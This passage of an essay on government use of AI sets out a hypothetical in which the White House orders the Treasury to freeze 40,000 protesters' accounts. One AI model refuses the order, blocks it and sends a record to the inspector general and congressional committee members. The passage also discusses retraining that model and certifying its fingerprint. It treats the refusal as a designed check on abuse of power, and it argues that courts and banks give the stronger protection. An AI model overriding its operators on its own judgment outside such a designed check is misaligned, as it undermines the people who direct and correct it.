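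A year later, the White House orders the Treasury to freeze the accounts of 40,000 people who attended protests, and attaches a legal opinion that they threaten national security. The Treasury official who has to enter the order can refuse, but the president can find someone else to do it. One model accepts the legal opinion, but the other finds no evidence of money laundering and refuses. That refusal stops the order and sends a record of it to the department's inspector general and to committee members from both parties. The president can dismiss the inspector general, as Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, but not the opposition's committee members.

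The White House then presses the second supplier to retrain its model. The supplier can refuse and risk losing the contract. If it retrains the model, the new version's fingerprint will not match the certified one, and the accountability office can refuse to certify the new version. The Treasury might run it anyway, because the Treasury controls the computers.

The order would then reach the banks without a court's signature. The banks have a reason to refuse it, because 40,000 customers could sue them, but the president could threaten them with investigations. If the Treasury has to get a judge's signature first, the judge can demand evidence about each person, and the accounts stay open until the judge agrees. The protesters then don't have to discover the freeze, hire lawyers and win a case while they can't reach their money.

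The second model's refusal gains time and alerts the president's opponents, but the court and the banks provide most of the protection, because they are outside the executive and the order cannot take effect without them. Congress could remove the signature requirement in an emergency, especially if the president's party controlled both chambers. If the government ran people's accounts itself, it could freeze them without asking any bank.
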